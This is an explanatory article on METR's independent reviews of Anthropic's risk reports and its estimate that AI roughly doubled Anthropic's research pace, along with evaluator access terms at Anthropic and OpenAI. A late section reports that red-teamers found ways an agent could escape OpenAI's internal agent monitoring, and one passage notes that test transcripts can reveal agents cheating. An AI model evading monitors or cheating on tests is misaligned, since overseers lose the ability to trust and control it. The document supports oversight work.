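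Anthropic also followed up only on the alarming answers. Employees who had answered "likely" because they imagined too easy a threshold could correct the mistake, but those who had answered "unlikely" because they imagined too hard a threshold could not, so the corrections could only make the model look weaker. METR added that employees may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than in a survey. It had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, but it had seen only summaries of the exchanges.

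Even 15 clear answers say little about what Anthropic's researchers in general believed. Suppose that a share p of them would have said yes, meaning that they thought the model at least 50% likely to reach the threshold. If Anthropic questions n of them at random, the chance that nobody says yes is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

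Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

For n = 15 the bound is about 20%, or 18% without the approximation. The survey result is therefore compatible with nearly one researcher in five believing that Opus 4.6 would probably reach the threshold. If the person who never answered had said yes, the bound would have risen to 26%. Anthropic would have needed about 300 answers, none of them yes, to lower the bound to 1%.

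This calculation makes the survey look more reliable than it is, because it assumes a random sample of people who answered independently and uses their answers after follow-up. In the first round, 5 of 16 respondents (31%) had not chosen the lowest option.

A bigger survey would show more precisely what the staff believed, but they could still be wrong, so METR treated the sample size as a minor issue and the reliability of people's judgment as a significant one. In its early-2025 trial, developers had badly misjudged how much AI was helping them. METR was especially sceptical that people who had spent little time with a model could estimate the most it might achieve with better tools. It asked Anthropic to describe in future what access respondents had to the model and for how long.

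METR also thought the survey's wording might influence staff's answers. The survey was titled "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey", and its opening line described the answers as a main input to the decision on ASL-4, a level in Anthropic's safety policy that calls for stronger protections. The label on the table with the key question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR did not think it was wrong to state the survey's purpose and classified the wording as a minor issue.

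### Faster research without full automation

Even a perfect survey would have left a gap in the argument, because Anthropic asked whether Opus 4.6 could take over research entirely, and METR pointed out that AI could speed up progress dramatically well before that. Models might do all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people still chose the overall direction.

In a hypothetical ten-week project, people spend two weeks deciding what to try and eight carrying it out. If AI cuts the eight weeks to one, the project takes three weeks, so this kind of research goes more than three times as fast with people still in charge. Real gains would be smaller wherever the eight weeks include training runs that AI cannot shorten. But the dangers Anthropic described come from rapid progress, which a company could achieve without replacing any of its researchers. METR was therefore uncertain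 whether ruling out full automation was enough to call the risk low.

METR also wanted an explicit argument for using AI research as a proxy for other fields. It thought Anthropic was probably right that AI research would be automated early, but the company had offered no comparison of how models perform across fields. Such a comparison could use experts' attempts to automate their own work, or controlled trials that measure how much AI helps people in each field. METR did not investigate this itself because it lacked expertise in areas such as biological weapons.

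### Why METR accepted the conclusion

METR wrote that it would likely have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion based only on the evidence in the original report. It agreed because it had tested Opus 4.6 itself, and because the model had been publicly available for months without any credible report that it had automated a dangerous field of research. Anthropic had also privately given METR examples of the model's mistakes, an analysis of how staff used it, and results from an index that combines many benchmarks. These helped, but METR still needed the outside evidence to call the risk very low.

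The months of public use are good evidence against full automation, which would be hard to miss. They are weaker evidence against a partial speed-up inside Anthropic, where staff have more computing power and better tools than most customers. They also can't justify Anthropic's decision to release Opus 4.6 in February, because the company didn't yet have the evidence that had accumulated by May. If a company uses a model only internally, it will never have evidence from public use.

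METR's grading system makes the February report look better than this reasoning suggests. METR calls an issue critical only if it would make METR disagree with the report's key conclusion. Since METR already believed the conclusion because of outside evidence, hardly any flaw in Anthropic's evidence could qualify, and METR marked none as critical. METR acknowledged that without the outside evidence it would probably have asked for much more information, and would have called some issues critical if the answers had not been good enough.

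METR began the review on 6 March, sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft on 14 April, and delivered two versions on 27 April. One assessed the report as it stood, while the other assumed that Anthropic would make two corrections METR expected, disclosing that one respondent had never directly answered and describing the assumed harness improvements as "modest", as the questionnaire had. Leaving out "modest" had slightly overstated the result, because staff had not ruled out what the model might do with major improvements. METR published both versions, recommended the original to readers, and promised another update if Anthropic's final changes affected its opinion.

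These corrections made the description of the survey more accurate but could not make the survey better evidence. In the updated version, the problems with the answer scale and the sample remained, and the argument about partial automation was still missing. For future reports, METR recommended neutral wording, more respondents and measures that might give earlier warning, such as algorithmic efficiency (how much computing power it takes to reach a given result) and spending on inputs to AI research.

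The review also applied only to Opus 4.6 and weaker models. By the time readers learned that the February argument was inadequate, Anthropic already had a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, which the argument did not cover.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic published its next risk report, a 186-page document covering February to July, on 14 August 2026. It again rated the risk from automated research as low, but a commentary for cybersecurity readers, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), noted that the company was now less confident in this view because its best task-based tests had saturated. The argument now depended on how fast Anthropic's models were improving.

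Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic had set a threshold at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then it planned to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development. Anthropic said in August that it did not believe it had reached the threshold, and it invited METR to examine the claim. According to thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, could also have requested an outside review of the report but had not.

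METR received a private version of the report and a large amount of other internal data. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares the private version with the public one. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

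From figures in the private report, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators, meaning measures that should move early, implied an acceleration of 1.97. An acceleration factor of this kind is a ratio:

acceleration = recent rate of progress / earlier rate of progress

For example, if an indicator used to rise by 10 points a year and now rises by 19.7, the factor is 1.97. At that pace, progress that used to take two years takes a year and five or six days. An error of about 1.5% in either rate would be enough to raise the factor to two.

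Nobody can measure the pace of research that precisely. Suppose, for illustration, that each rate has a standard error of 10% and that the errors are independent. The standard error of the ratio is then about 14%, and the 95% interval around 1.97 runs from about 1.4 to 2.5. If the distribution is symmetric, the true factor has about a 46% chance of exceeding two. Anthropic's belief that its estimate was probably too high would lower this chance, but not to a negligible level. Any realistic error sizes would also leave two well inside the interval.

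Anthropic's public wording, "not yet by a factor of 2", was defensible as a best guess, but it left out the most important thing the company knew, which was how close to 2 the factor might be. The wording fits a factor of 1.3, which gives under 16 months of progress in a year, as well as it fits 1.97, which gives almost 24. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. That is right, especially for a threshold meant as an early warning, because a company that waits until it is sure it has crossed the threshold loses the time the warning was meant to provide.

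METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but considers it plausible that these models had already crossed the early warning threshold. The two judgments are compatible because a company can reach a point that calls for more precautions before its models become likely to cause a catastrophe.

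Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, and thezvi quotes her as saying that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold. She was drawing on METR's separate study of Anthropic, which found that the pace of improvement in October was about twice the earlier rate. Part of the difference may therefore come from the three months in between. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, responded to that study by saying that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where the company stood under its safety policy.

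### Which errors a document review can catch

Outsiders can find gaps in an argument more easily than other errors. A careful reader of the public February report could have noticed that Anthropic ruled out full automation but said too little about a partial speed-up. METR needed the questionnaire, but not the responses, to see how its wording might influence people's answers.

A reviewer needs the source material to catch a misleading summary. METR learned of the missing answer because it could question Anthropic, which replied candidly. It could compare the two accounts of the speed-up because it had the private report. Public readers could not have found either problem.

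Even a private report contains only a company's account of its evidence. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) used only the internal version of the August report, and they called their review relatively lightweight. With the same access, a reviewer of the automated-research section could have calculated the 1.97 figure but would have had to trust the inputs.

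A reviewer needs raw records to check those numbers. For the survey, a reviewer would have needed the 16 original answers and the messages to the five people Anthropic contacted, which could be read in an afternoon. For a capability test, the reviewer needs transcripts, which can show that an agent cheated or that a crashed run was counted as a failure. For an indicator of progress, the reviewer needs the individual scores and dates to redo the calculation with different starting points. The records also have to be complete, but in the February review Anthropic gave METR only some results from its monitoring for signs of acceleration.

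Other mistakes can go undetected even when the records are complete and honest, because the people who kept them did not know anything was wrong. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* says that one of the company's classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous uses of its models, had a gap for eleven months without the company noticing. During that time, a reviewer would have read a sincere description of a working safeguard. Someone who sent test requests through the system might have found the gap. Tests of research ability have the same weakness. If staff load the wrong checkpoint under the right name, the logs may look normal, and only a new run with a verified model would reveal the error.

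Nobody can rerun the February survey the way they could rerun a capability test on a checkpoint the company has kept, because Anthropic's staff now know how Opus 4.6 turned out.

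## METR's measurement of research speed-up inside Anthropic

METR reviewed the August risk report as part of a larger study that tried to measure independently how fast Anthropic was improving its models. It published the results on 5 November 2026 in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI probably accounted for most of the increase. It was very uncertain about the size of the increase and would not have been surprised if the true rate were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Not everyone on its team accepted the central estimate.

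METR could use Anthropic's records to measure how the pace of progress changed over time. To work out how much of that change AI caused, it had to estimate how the same year would have gone with less help from AI, which nobody has observed. Its finding about how much the pace changed is therefore better supported than its finding about how much AI contributed.

METR had not expected to find much acceleration. Improvements tend to get harder to find, and progress depends heavily on growing computing power, so METR thought a clear acceleration would require some other input to grow remarkably fast. METR worries that if AI does speed up its own development a lot, extreme and dangerous capabilities could appear suddenly.

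### What Anthropic supplied

The assessment ran from 12 August to 29 October. thezvi reproduces METR's summary of the data it could see, which included:

- benchmark scores for internal models, with sample tasks, answers and the amount agents spent on them
- historical figures on algorithmic efficiency, on the strength of models after pretraining (the long first stage, in which a model learns to predict text) and after reinforcement learning, and on how well Anthropic used its chips and data
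- training compute in many separate areas
- headcount, and which members of staff had contributed to which advances
- the amount of code written, spending on AI agents, and staff surveys by team
- internal analyses, and documents on research that AI had done autonomously.

METR also held about 15 interviews with key staff. The interviews had a wide scope, fixed in advance, that excluded particularly sensitive topics. In a few cases, Anthropic refused to supply relevant information that it considered too sensitive.

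METR worked only from records and conversations. According to Brinsa, METR neither asked for nor received the chance to try the unreleased models. It had tested internal models directly in the four-company pilot, so it had less access to the models this time, but it saw far more about how Anthropic makes its models.

Two Anthropic researchers worked closely with METR throughout, meeting its staff often, collecting data, doing analysis and commenting on its work. METR believed that nobody at Anthropic knew more about measuring the acceleration. They could keep METR from misreading an internal measure whose definition had changed halfway through the year, a mistake an outsider could easily make. But they also had some influence over what METR saw. A company can calculate something like algorithmic efficiency in many ways, and the person who picks one can affect the result without falsifying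 anything. METR kept control of its methods and conclusions, which limits this problem but doesn't remove it.

Anthropic had reasons to welcome either a high or a low figure. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* notes that the company was about to sell shares to the public, and investors may like rapid progress. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called in September for AI companies to slow down, and a high figure would make that call look more urgent. But a high figure would also suggest that Anthropic had crossed the early warning threshold in its own safety policy, and in August the company had told the public that it had not crossed it.

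### How the index combines benchmarks

METR's main measure of the pace is a single capability score for each model. Individual benchmarks can't provide a long trend because, as Epoch AI points out, they tend to saturate within one to three years. The Epoch Capabilities Index links many benchmarks so that models can be compared on one scale even if they took different tests. Anthropic uses its own version, AECI. According to the explainer *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, AECI covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, combined with Epoch's public data.

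The index relies on item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of students and the difficulty of questions at the same time. In its basic form:

expected score = σ( a · (C − D) )

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a sets how sharply scores rise as models get better. METR uses the same function σ for time horizons. A computer searches for the values of C, D and a that best match all the known scores.

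Suppose that a is 0.1 for every benchmark. Model A scores 50% on an easy benchmark, so its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, which we can set at 120. Model B scores 73% on the same benchmark. Since σ(1) is 0.73, B's capability is 130. B scores only 27% on a hard benchmark, so that benchmark's difficulty is 140. If model C then scores 50% on the hard benchmark, its capability is also 140. Because B was tested on both benchmarks, this works even if C was never tested on the easy one.

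The links matter most where few models have been tested on both of two groups of benchmarks. Anthropic's internal benchmarks have only sparse links to the public ones, so its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's. An outsider can't use Epoch's index to tell whether a competitor's model is ahead of one of Anthropic's internal models.

The benchmarks in the index also mostly cover tasks whose results are easy to verify, and the pilot found that agents are strongest on such tasks. METR lists this narrow coverage among the reasons its estimate may be too high. A model's score on the index could rise quickly while its judgment about which experiment should get 1,000 GPUs improved much more slowly.

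### From two slopes to 1.9

To detect an acceleration, Anthropic plots each model's score against time and fits two straight lines, one on each side of a break date. If the lines meet at the break, the model is:

score = s + b₁ · (t − T) before the break
score = s + b₂ · (t − T) after the break

T is the break date, here October 2025, and s is the score at T. The slopes b₁ and b₂ are the points gained per year, and the acceleration is b₂ / b₁.

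dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, took METR's published graph and had Claude Opus 5.5 redraw it in several ways. The recent trend there is about 29 points a year. Dividing by METR's ratio of 1.9 gives an earlier slope of about 15 points a year. So a company whose best model scored 150 in October 2025 would have expected to reach 165 a year later and instead reached 179. At the old rate, those 29 points would have taken almost 23 months.

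METR's 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 1.5 to 2.8, meaning that a year of Anthropic's progress would have taken about 18 to 34 months at the earlier pace. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR as saying that the past year's gain on benchmarks appears to match that of the two years beginning in October 2023.

### Choices that move the estimate

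The interval is narrower than the real uncertainty. According to Brinsa, it covers only the error in each model's score, and other reasonable choices give quite different ratios.

| Analysis | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis, including the newest internal models | 1.9 |
| Anthropic's figure in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, without those models | 1.7 |
| dprkay's alternative: a jump at Claude Mythos, then a steeper line | 1.63 after the jump |
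| Other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed | 1.1 to 2.9 |

The assumption about difficulty has the largest effect because capability has no natural unit. Adding 100 to every score or multiplying them all by ten would leave the ratio of the slopes unchanged, but stretching only the top of the scale would change it. If the 29 recent points were worth 20 of the earlier ones, the ratio would fall from 1.9 to 1.3. Benchmark scores alone can't determine which scale is right, and METR said most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. At the low end, a ratio of 1.1 would leave hardly any acceleration to explain.

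Including Anthropic's unreleased models raised the estimate from 1.7 to 1.9, Infobae reports. These were Anthropic's newest models, and a line fitted to a year of data depends heavily on the most recent points. METR knew them as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, according to The Indian Express.

These extra points may add less information than they seem to. dprkay noticed that Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 have the same dates as public models and score within 1.7 points of them, or about three weeks of progress at the recent rate. dprkay infers that each pair is two checkpoints of the same pretrained model. If so, the two scores in a pair partly measure the same advance, and fitting them as independent points will make the result look more certain than it should.

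METR placed unreleased models on the timeline by the date they became available to most Anthropic employees. If an analyst used that date for new models but the public release date for old ones, and public release came two months after internal availability, a gain that took twelve months would appear to have taken ten, making the slope 20% too high. There is no sign that METR made this mistake, but an outsider needs records of internal use as well as scores to avoid it.

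The claim that there was one big jump matters for forecasting. Anthropic's Mythos models belong to a larger class than its Opus models, so switching to bigger models could have raised the scores once without changing the pace of research. METR's data are evidence against a jump with no change in pace. dprkay accepts this but finds that a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits well. If so, Anthropic would still make almost as much progress in a year as it used to make in 20 months, but part of last year's gain would not repeat.

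The choice of break date can also hide or exaggerate a change. Suppose the true pace was 15 points a year until January 2026 and 30 after that. With the break at October 2025, the average over the following year would be about 26 points, or 1.75 times the earlier pace, even though the pace had doubled. Conversely, an analyst who looks at the graph first and puts the break just before a run of good models will tend to find an acceleration even in noise.

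It is also unclear what the recent pace should be compared with. METR acknowledges that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the company's normal rate was 20 points a year and it grew by only 15 a year in that period, a recent rate of 29 would be 1.9 times the 2023 to 2025 rate but only 1.45 times the normal one, and some of the acceleration would be a return to normal.

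METR's overall judgment also used evidence other than the index, which is probably why its range of 1.3 to 3 differs from the confidence interval. A rough check that needs no data from Anthropic also gives an acceleration of about 1.9. METR's time horizons doubled every 207 days on average up to 2025, and the doubling time reported in November 2026 was 3.6 months, or about 110 days. The match is partly luck, since time horizons cover several companies and the earlier average goes back to 2019, but it makes an acceleration near 1.1 harder to believe.

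### The case that AI caused it

METR says it is confident that faster growth in training compute, the obvious alternative explanation, did not cause the acceleration. In a simple model, a company's score rises by the same number of points each time its compute is multiplied by the same factor, so compute that grows fourfold every year raises the score at a constant rate. Doubling that rate through compute alone would require sixteenfold annual growth, which would be hard to miss in the figures that Anthropic supplied.

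This leaves everything that makes better use of the same compute, such as new training methods, better data, and more or faster researchers. Chips used for experiments are a separate factor from chips used for the final training run, and a company with more chips for experiments can test more ideas. AI could have contributed to most of these factors.

In interviews, METR heard that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, though there were some signs that work done by AI alone would soon matter more. Brinsa reports that one researcher recalled that some experiments never got done because coding a single idea could take a day or two. With AI's help, people now try far more ideas. Brinsa also reports that another researcher named hiring as probably the biggest factor.

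In informal polls on Anthropic's Slack, staff estimated that the most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive in October, double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. They voted with emoji reactions, which colleagues can normally see. METR treated the results as very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and because a faster researcher does not make the whole company faster by the same amount.

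It is possible to reconcile the two figures. Say that staff work takes up 55% of the time a research project needs, and that the rest is waiting for training runs and experiments. If AI makes the staff work 12 times as fast, the project takes

0.45 + 0.55/12 ≈ 0.50

of its original time, so the company moves twice as fast. On the same assumptions, a sixfold gain already gives 1.85. Doubling everyone's productivity from six to twelve would then add very little, and no improvement in staff work could push the company past 1/0.45, or about 2.2. So a doubling in pace is compatible with the polls, as METR says, but it would be compatible with a wide range of other poll results as well.

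METR subjectively estimates that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, which implies that Anthropic would have sped up only modestly without the additional help from AI. If the pace rose from 1 to 2 and the contributions add, AI supplied 0.8 of the increase, and the other factors alone would have raised the pace to 1.2 times the old rate. If the contributions multiply, the other factors alone would have raised it to 2^0.2, or about 1.15, times the old rate.

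It could also understate how much AI helps the company. Researchers were already using AI before October 2025, so the earlier pace includes some help from it. If improvements were also getting harder to find, progress without AI might have slowed, so AI would have had to offset that slowdown before it could produce any acceleration.

### A late change in training methods

The best rival explanation comes from a blogger outside METR, nostalgebraist. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts begun in 2024, points out that the whole AI industry had a very similar acceleration earlier. Epoch AI dates it to April 2024, when growth in the best score on its index rose by 90%. This roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which companies train with large amounts of reinforcement learning to write out a chain of thought before answering. Hardly anyone credits AI agents with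 that acceleration, since the agents of 2024 were not good enough to cause it.

When nostalgebraist analyzed the companies separately, the 2024 acceleration was OpenAI's. Anthropic's trend did not accelerate until late 2025, when it sped up by about the same factor. That change is visible in Epoch's public index, without any internal models. nostalgebraist argues that if AI assistance had caused a new acceleration on top of the old one, the industry's best scores should by now be rising at about four times their original rate. Instead, each company seems to have doubled its pace once. Perhaps Anthropic got large-scale reinforcement learning working later than OpenAI did.

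This fits the public data well, and METR partly agrees, since it thinks causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025. The disagreement is about what has happened since. METR had internal figures on reinforcement learning and on training compute in each area, so it could check whether a new method was still driving the gains. It concluded that AI was the main cause by October 2026, but outsiders can't see much of the evidence for this.

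A single straight line fits the period after October 2025 reasonably well, which suggests that the total acceleration stayed the same. If it did, and AI's share grew to about 80% during that year, as in METR's account, the other causes must have faded about as fast as AI's contribution grew. That can happen, for example, if a new training method brings large gains at first and smaller ones later. The pace may also have risen during the year, with too few models on the graph for the curve to show. METR does report evidence that some growth rates have increased further in recent months, and lists this as a reason its estimate could be too low.

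The argument from OpenAI's trend is also weak in one respect, because it uses only released models. Anthropic's acceleration looks smaller when its internal models are excluded. If OpenAI's unreleased models have similarly pulled ahead of its released ones, a second bend in its trend might not be visible yet.

The two explanations may also overlap. Reinforcement learning needs huge numbers of tasks and reliable ways to grade them, and AI can help create both. If Anthropic's training improved because Claude produced better tasks, whether to credit the method or the AI is partly a matter of definition.

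Money may also have contributed to the speed-up. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, estimates that Anthropic's revenue is growing about tenfold a year, compared with three- to fourfold for OpenAI. That growth pays for many new researchers and experiments, which fits the comment about hiring. METR could take hiring into account because it had headcount figures and records of who contributed to which advance. But Anthropic's staff didn't agree on how much of the speed-up came from AI, so the 80% figure is best treated as a rough guess.

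Later data should help distinguish these explanations. If the cause was a one-time change of method, Anthropic's line should be steeper but straight, as OpenAI's was after such a change. If AI is the main cause and keeps getting better at research, the line should keep getting steeper unless something else holds it back.

### The search for bottlenecks

METR therefore looked for anything that might hold back further progress over the next 12 months. It considered limits on algorithmic progress, on compute for training and experiments, and on data. It saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck in any of them, and inferred a significant risk that further progress would lead to even faster acceleration.

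This conflicts with the simple calculation above, in which waiting for computers caps the speed-up at 2.2. The calculation assumes that AI only makes people's work faster. Researchers can also use AI to shorten the 45% of the time spent waiting, by designing experiments that need less computing power, stopping hopeless runs early, or finding a more efficient training method. The main uncertainty is whether such gains can keep up with the growing number of ideas to test, which is hard to judge from past records.

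METR says it is not confident in its current assessment. Its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, so the information that Anthropic refused to supply might have changed it again.

According to thezvi, Anthropic redacted the analysis, so readers can't extend it. thezvi still concludes that a naive extrapolation from the result puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs its own successors without people, less than a year away. The study is weak evidence for any particular date. METR found no obstacle, which is some evidence that none is close, but a bottleneck may only become visible once a company reaches it.

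### The hundred-page report

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Under the terms of the study, Anthropic could remove any information that was not already public, and METR could disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended on the missing material. METR was able to share its highest-level conclusions freely, but it says Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence it had found most informative for them. The detailed description of the data METR had received was also cut to a summary.

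METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. It says this table and notes elsewhere in the text cover every redaction that mattered to its conclusions, though some were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted removed. This is better than the pilot, where METR did not flag the removal of details that supported its main claims. Readers can see where evidence was withheld, but they can't judge how strong it is or whether some of it contradicts METR's conclusions.

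METR wrote that the public has to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". This is partly because much of the evidence Anthropic removed had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were very unsure how to combine it. Readers therefore have to trust METR to weigh conflicting evidence as well as report it accurately, and METR's own team did not fully agree on how to weigh it.

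Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who responded for the company, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In the post that ETV Bharat reproduces, he said that the details of what is driving the speed-up are commercially sensitive, and that publishing them would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the dangers METR worries about. He thought Anthropic had made the right trade-off but said it was still weighing the pros and cons.

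The safety argument for the redactions is serious. If METR is right about the cause, a precise account of how Anthropic uses AI in its research would help every competitor, including those with weaker safeguards. The argument is most convincing for methods and least convincing for broad results. Learning how far METR's estimates differed between kinds of evidence would help a competitor very little, and KSL reports that the redactions limited how METR could communicate its more detailed estimates of the acceleration. The safety and commercial reasons also tend to cover the same passages, because whatever would help a competitor go faster is commercially valuable, so an outsider can't tell which cuts Anthropic would have made for safety alone.

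Both reasons apply to publishing the full report, but neither rules out showing it to someone else in confidence. thezvi backs the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress should subpoena it. A second group of experts could read the same 100 pages and say whether they would also have arrived at the figures of about two and 80%. That would test METR's judgment, the part readers currently have to take on trust, without revealing anything to competitors.

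### What METR could check

Even METR could verify only some of the inputs to its estimates. It could redo calculations, question people and look for inconsistencies, but it could not reproduce the new models' scores because it had no access to those models.

| Input | What METR could check | What it had to accept from Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| The ratio of slopes | The arithmetic, and the effect of other models, dates and assumptions | The scores and dates |
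| Scores of public models | Whether its own tests of the same models show a similar trend | Results on private benchmarks |
| Scores of unreleased models | Sample tasks and answers | Which checkpoint produced each score, and whether any models or runs were missing |
| Training compute | Whether the figures agree with each other and with what staff said | The underlying records |
| AI's effect on staff | The reasoning of the people it interviewed | The results of internal polls and surveys |

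The third row is the most important, because the newest models raised the estimate and nobody outside Anthropic could test them. As with GPT-5, METR could run its own tests once such a model is public, but if Anthropic trained the model further before release, any difference in the results would be hard to interpret.

An error in the scores would not necessarily affect the ratio. If Anthropic's harness inflated every model's score by five points, both slopes would stay the same. But if the company had improved its harness or put more effort into elicitation since October 2025, newer models would gain more than older ones, and some of the apparent acceleration would come from better testing. Anthropic could check for this at little expense by rerunning a few old models with the current setup.

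The analysis that McCandlish promised from Anthropic would be most useful if it included such a comparison and gave the ratio for several break dates and sets of models. Publishing these results would not reveal to competitors how to train a better model.

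## Terms of access, publication and pay

Anthropic let a METR team start working inside the company two weeks before METR finished its study of Anthropic's records. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), dated 15 October, Anthropic promised the team "employee-like access". OpenAI had tried a smaller arrangement over the summer. Embedded evaluators can read code and internal records that a company would never send to an outsider. But they need the company's permission to be there, so the value of their findings depends heavily on what the agreement lets them see and publish.

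### Anthropic's three tiers

NDTV reports that six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same internal access as the company's own risk-assessment teams. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic also encourages its staff to tell the METR team whatever they would tell a colleague who works on alignment risks.

Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture are off limits to the evaluators. Of these, architecture matters most for assessing AI research, because a better architecture is one way to get more capability from the same computing power. METR also used architectural information in its four-company pilot to judge whether models could reason at length without writing anything down. Anthropic fears leaks because the evaluators may also work for other companies, according to Clubic's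 *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. Anthropic says it will generally try to share architectural details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it.

METR can publish its views on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic has no veto. Anthropic can require redactions only within narrow categories agreed in advance, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing the redacted material. In the speed-up study, Anthropic could remove anything that was not already public. How much the new terms improve on that depends on the list of categories. UA.News gives the three kinds of excluded information as examples, so there may be others. If the list also covers training methods and computing power, which Anthropic considers commercially sensitive, a future report on research speed-up could lose much of the same evidence as the earlier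 study.

So far only METR has these terms. Anthropic is developing three tiers:

- Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report on this basis.
- Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can publicly challenge.
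- METR's tier adds employee-like access, with publication rights similar to those of the middle tier.

Anthropic wants to approve reports by new evaluators while they learn how its models operate, according to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. That would let the company block a correct finding that it dislikes. New evaluators may well misread an internal measure, but a right to comment would be enough to correct such mistakes. Anthropic also decides which evaluators get more access and freedom to publish. It will consider giving SecureBio both after the current review, which gives SecureBio a reason to keep the company happy.

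### Two evaluators at OpenAI

In OpenAI's pilot, which ran from 21 July to 11 August 2026, one researcher from METR and one from the nonprofit Redwood Research tested the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its internal AI agents. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes deep access to code, documentation and the monitors' prompts and settings. The researchers found several ways an agent could have escaped monitoring, and OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its production safeguards.

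The broadcaster CNA reports that the evaluators worked under escort, on OpenAI devices that never left the premises. They wrote a 61-page report for the company and agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary. Unlike in some earlier evaluations, the evaluators could not independently disclose that it had done so.

| Term | Anthropic, from 15 October 2026 | OpenAI, 21 July to 11 August 2026 |
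|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Six from METR | One from METR, one from Redwood Research |
| Working conditions | Company hardware and office space | Company devices that stayed on site; escort |
| Internal access | Roughly that of Anthropic's risk-assessment teams | Code, documentation, monitor prompts and settings |
| Contact with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Interviews with about a dozen researchers and engineers |
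| Publication | METR's own assessments, with no company veto | A broad summary of the internal report |
| Company's redaction right | Narrow categories fixed in advance | Sensitive information |
| Can evaluators disclose redactions? | Yes, and they can criticise them | Not independently |

The arrangements also differ in scale. If all six METR employees are at Anthropic full time, they work as many hours in one week as the two evaluators at OpenAI did in three weeks.

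Secrecy was easier to justify at OpenAI than in most of METR's work, because instructions for evading a monitor are dangerous until someone fixes the weakness they exploit. That is a good reason to withhold the instructions, but a poor one to forbid evaluators from disclosing that something is missing, since readers then cannot tell a complete summary from a heavily cut one. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI's standard practice is to let evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions, so the pilot was stricter than the company's norm. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

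### METR's conditions

METR published its current principles for such work in *Our approach to working with AI companies* in October 2026. It wants to disclose the scope of each assessment, what the company refused to show and what the company redacted. It also asks for private interviews with staff and prompt publication.

Disclosing refusals would end the option, which METR gave companies in the four-company pilot, to withdraw without public notice. Private interviews could help check answers that METR had to take on trust when it tested GPT-5, such as whether staff had a better internal tool. An engineer who knows of one, or of a test run that the company left out, is more likely to mention it when no manager is listening. A late report may describe a system that no longer exists. OpenAI was already expanding its monitoring during the summer pilot, and the public summary came out ten weeks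 after the pilot ended.

For experiments, METR would ideally like the access to code and infrastructure that an employee studying similar questions would have, including training code. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) uses this standard to criticise OpenAI's next set of agreements. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.)

### OpenAI's November agreements

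In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators employee-like access. On 16 November the company announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. It said they would receive some of the resources its own researchers use, including checkpoints, source code and training data, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

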